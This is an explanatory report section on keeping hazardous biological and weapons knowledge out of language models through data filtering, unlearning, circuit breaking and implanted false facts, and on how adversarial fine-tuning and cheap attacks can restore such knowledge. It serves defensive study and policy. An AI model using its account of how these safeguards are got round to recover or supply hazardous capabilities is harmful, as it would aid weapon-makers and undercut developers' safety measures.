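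Someone may already have collected the hazardous text that a filtered model lacks. A state laboratory, for example, may have both the papers and the experts. The text that a developer filters out could also help an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs as a precaution. Developers should guard the removed text carefully, or delete it if they no longer need it.

The cost per user also falls if one team publishes its modified model, because a team that spends $50,000 on data can supply everyone who downloads the model. A developer should therefore ask whether anyone is likely to spend that much, rather than whether a typical user could afford to.

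An attacker may not need to break the safeguard if an equally capable open-weight model without one is available. Tse and colleagues say that a release adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. By the same reasoning, filtering one model achieves little while people can download an unfiltered one of similar ability. Filtering should matter most when the model is more capable than other open-weight models, or when several developers filter theirs.

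### When pretraining is already over

Filtering has to come before pretraining, so the developer must decide which subjects are hazardous before knowing what the model will be able to do. The filtering itself is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. Those 2,880 processor-hours would cost about $14,000 to $15,000 at AWS's list prices.

A filter that doesn't work is much more expensive. Casper and colleagues warn that the failure may only show at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again. Testing the filter on small models first should reduce this risk, but the results may not carry over to large ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested protein sequence models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training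 data reduced performance on those proteins more in larger models, and restoring that performance also took more resources.

If a developer notices a hazard only after pretraining, it can still use unlearning or implantation. Kale and Harris (2026) point out in *ConceptGuard* that hazardous knowledge can also enter when third parties fine-tune a model on data the original developer has little control over. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model is in a similar position because it had no say in the model's pretraining data.

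The options for a developer who can't retrain depend on how far the model has got:

- If annealing has not begun, the developer can filter the annealing data. O'Brien and colleagues always filtered both stages, so the benefit of filtering annealing alone is unknown.
- If the model is finished but the weights are private, the developer can add circuit breaking and offer access only through prompts. If it also needs to offer fine-tuning, it can repeat the unlearning after each customer's run.
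- If it had planned to publish the weights, it can postpone the release and filter the data for the next model. It could also distil the unlearned model into a new one.
- If the weights are already public, it can't undo the release. It can warn others about the hazard and ask hosting sites to remove copies, but people who have downloaded the model will still have it.

For a serious hazard, unlearning is a poor substitute for filtering if the model's weights will be published, because its protection depends on nobody running an attack that takes little compute.

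Implanting false facts is most practical when the hazard is a short list of specific facts and the weights will stay private. It may also appeal to a developer who finds a hazard late, since they can write the documents in advance and train on them quickly. Casper and colleagues list interference with other interventions among the problems of editing a model's beliefs. Combining implantation with circuit breaking on the same subject makes little sense, because the circuit breaker would probably interrupt the false answer too.

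### Researchers who need the removed knowledge

A vaccine researcher may need the same virology that a developer removes to hinder a weapon-maker. Filtering out whole documents withholds it from both. Unlearning could in principle be more selective, but current methods are not good at this.

Kale and Harris tested how selectively unlearning works, using 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign texts about the same concepts, such as cybersecurity. They fine-tuned models on both kinds of text, then applied unlearning to the harmful texts. In a model with 3 billion weights, gradient ascent with a retain term cut the overlap with the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12. But it also cut the overlap with the benign answers from 0.70 to 0.09, below its level before fine-tuning. Across the methods they tried, including RMU, unlearned models were much worse at separating harmful from benign uses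 than a model fine-tuned only on the benign texts.

This result may not carry over directly to biology. The models had only just learned the material, and a language model had written the harmful texts. Every text in the test was also already labelled as harmful or benign, whereas a single virology paper may have both harmful and benign uses.

When the weights are private, a provider can limit the loss of useful knowledge by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use material that only trusted users can access, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The provider could check users' identities, record what they look up and withdraw access if they misuse it.

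Circuit breaking would stop the model from using the documents even for an approved researcher. If the provider keeps the circuit breaker as separate adapters, as the usual design allows, the provider could leave the adapters out for these users.

Access to a database may still not make up for the missing training. The filtered models scored slightly below the unfiltered one even when given the right abstract, and a researcher's questions are usually harder than that. A provider could instead train the filtered model further on the removed text and give that version to trusted users. If it used unlearning, it could give them the original model. Either would probably be more useful to a biologist than a database, but anyone who stole it would have a model that already contains the dangerous knowledge.

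The arrangement can't restrict an open-weight model in the same way, because the provider can control access to its own database, but anyone who has similar documents can give them to the model.

### What developers say they do

Developers report filtering more often than they report how well it worked. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements from several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. One is Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the statements gave precise details of what the developer filtered, how, how much it removed or how it measured success, so a reader can't tell whether a company removed most of a hazardous subject or only a few websites.

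Anthropic has published more detail about an experiment in which it filtered training data for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team tried six ways to build a classifier to score documents, then removed those that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The experiment does not by itself show that Anthropic trained its released models this way.

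OpenAI's gpt-oss shows why a developer's statement that it filtered its data is not enough. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues (2025) found the model's filtering ineffective. They suggest that the results of filtering may depend on how developers carry it out, but model cards, the short technical descriptions published with models, often leave out how much data the developer removed. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

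Even detailed research can lead to overstated claims. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But in the experiments, the filtered models gained proxy knowledge during adversarial fine-tuning, although they remained behind the unfiltered model. A developer making a similar claim should publish the model's scores before, during and after the attack.

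There is less information about unlearning and false facts. Casper and colleagues discuss both as research subjects and do not name a released model that uses either. They also call for researchers to demonstrate realistic uses for edited beliefs, which suggests that few exist. This is only weak evidence about what companies do in private, because a developer that had implanted false facts might not disclose it, to avoid warning attackers that the model's answers can't be trusted.
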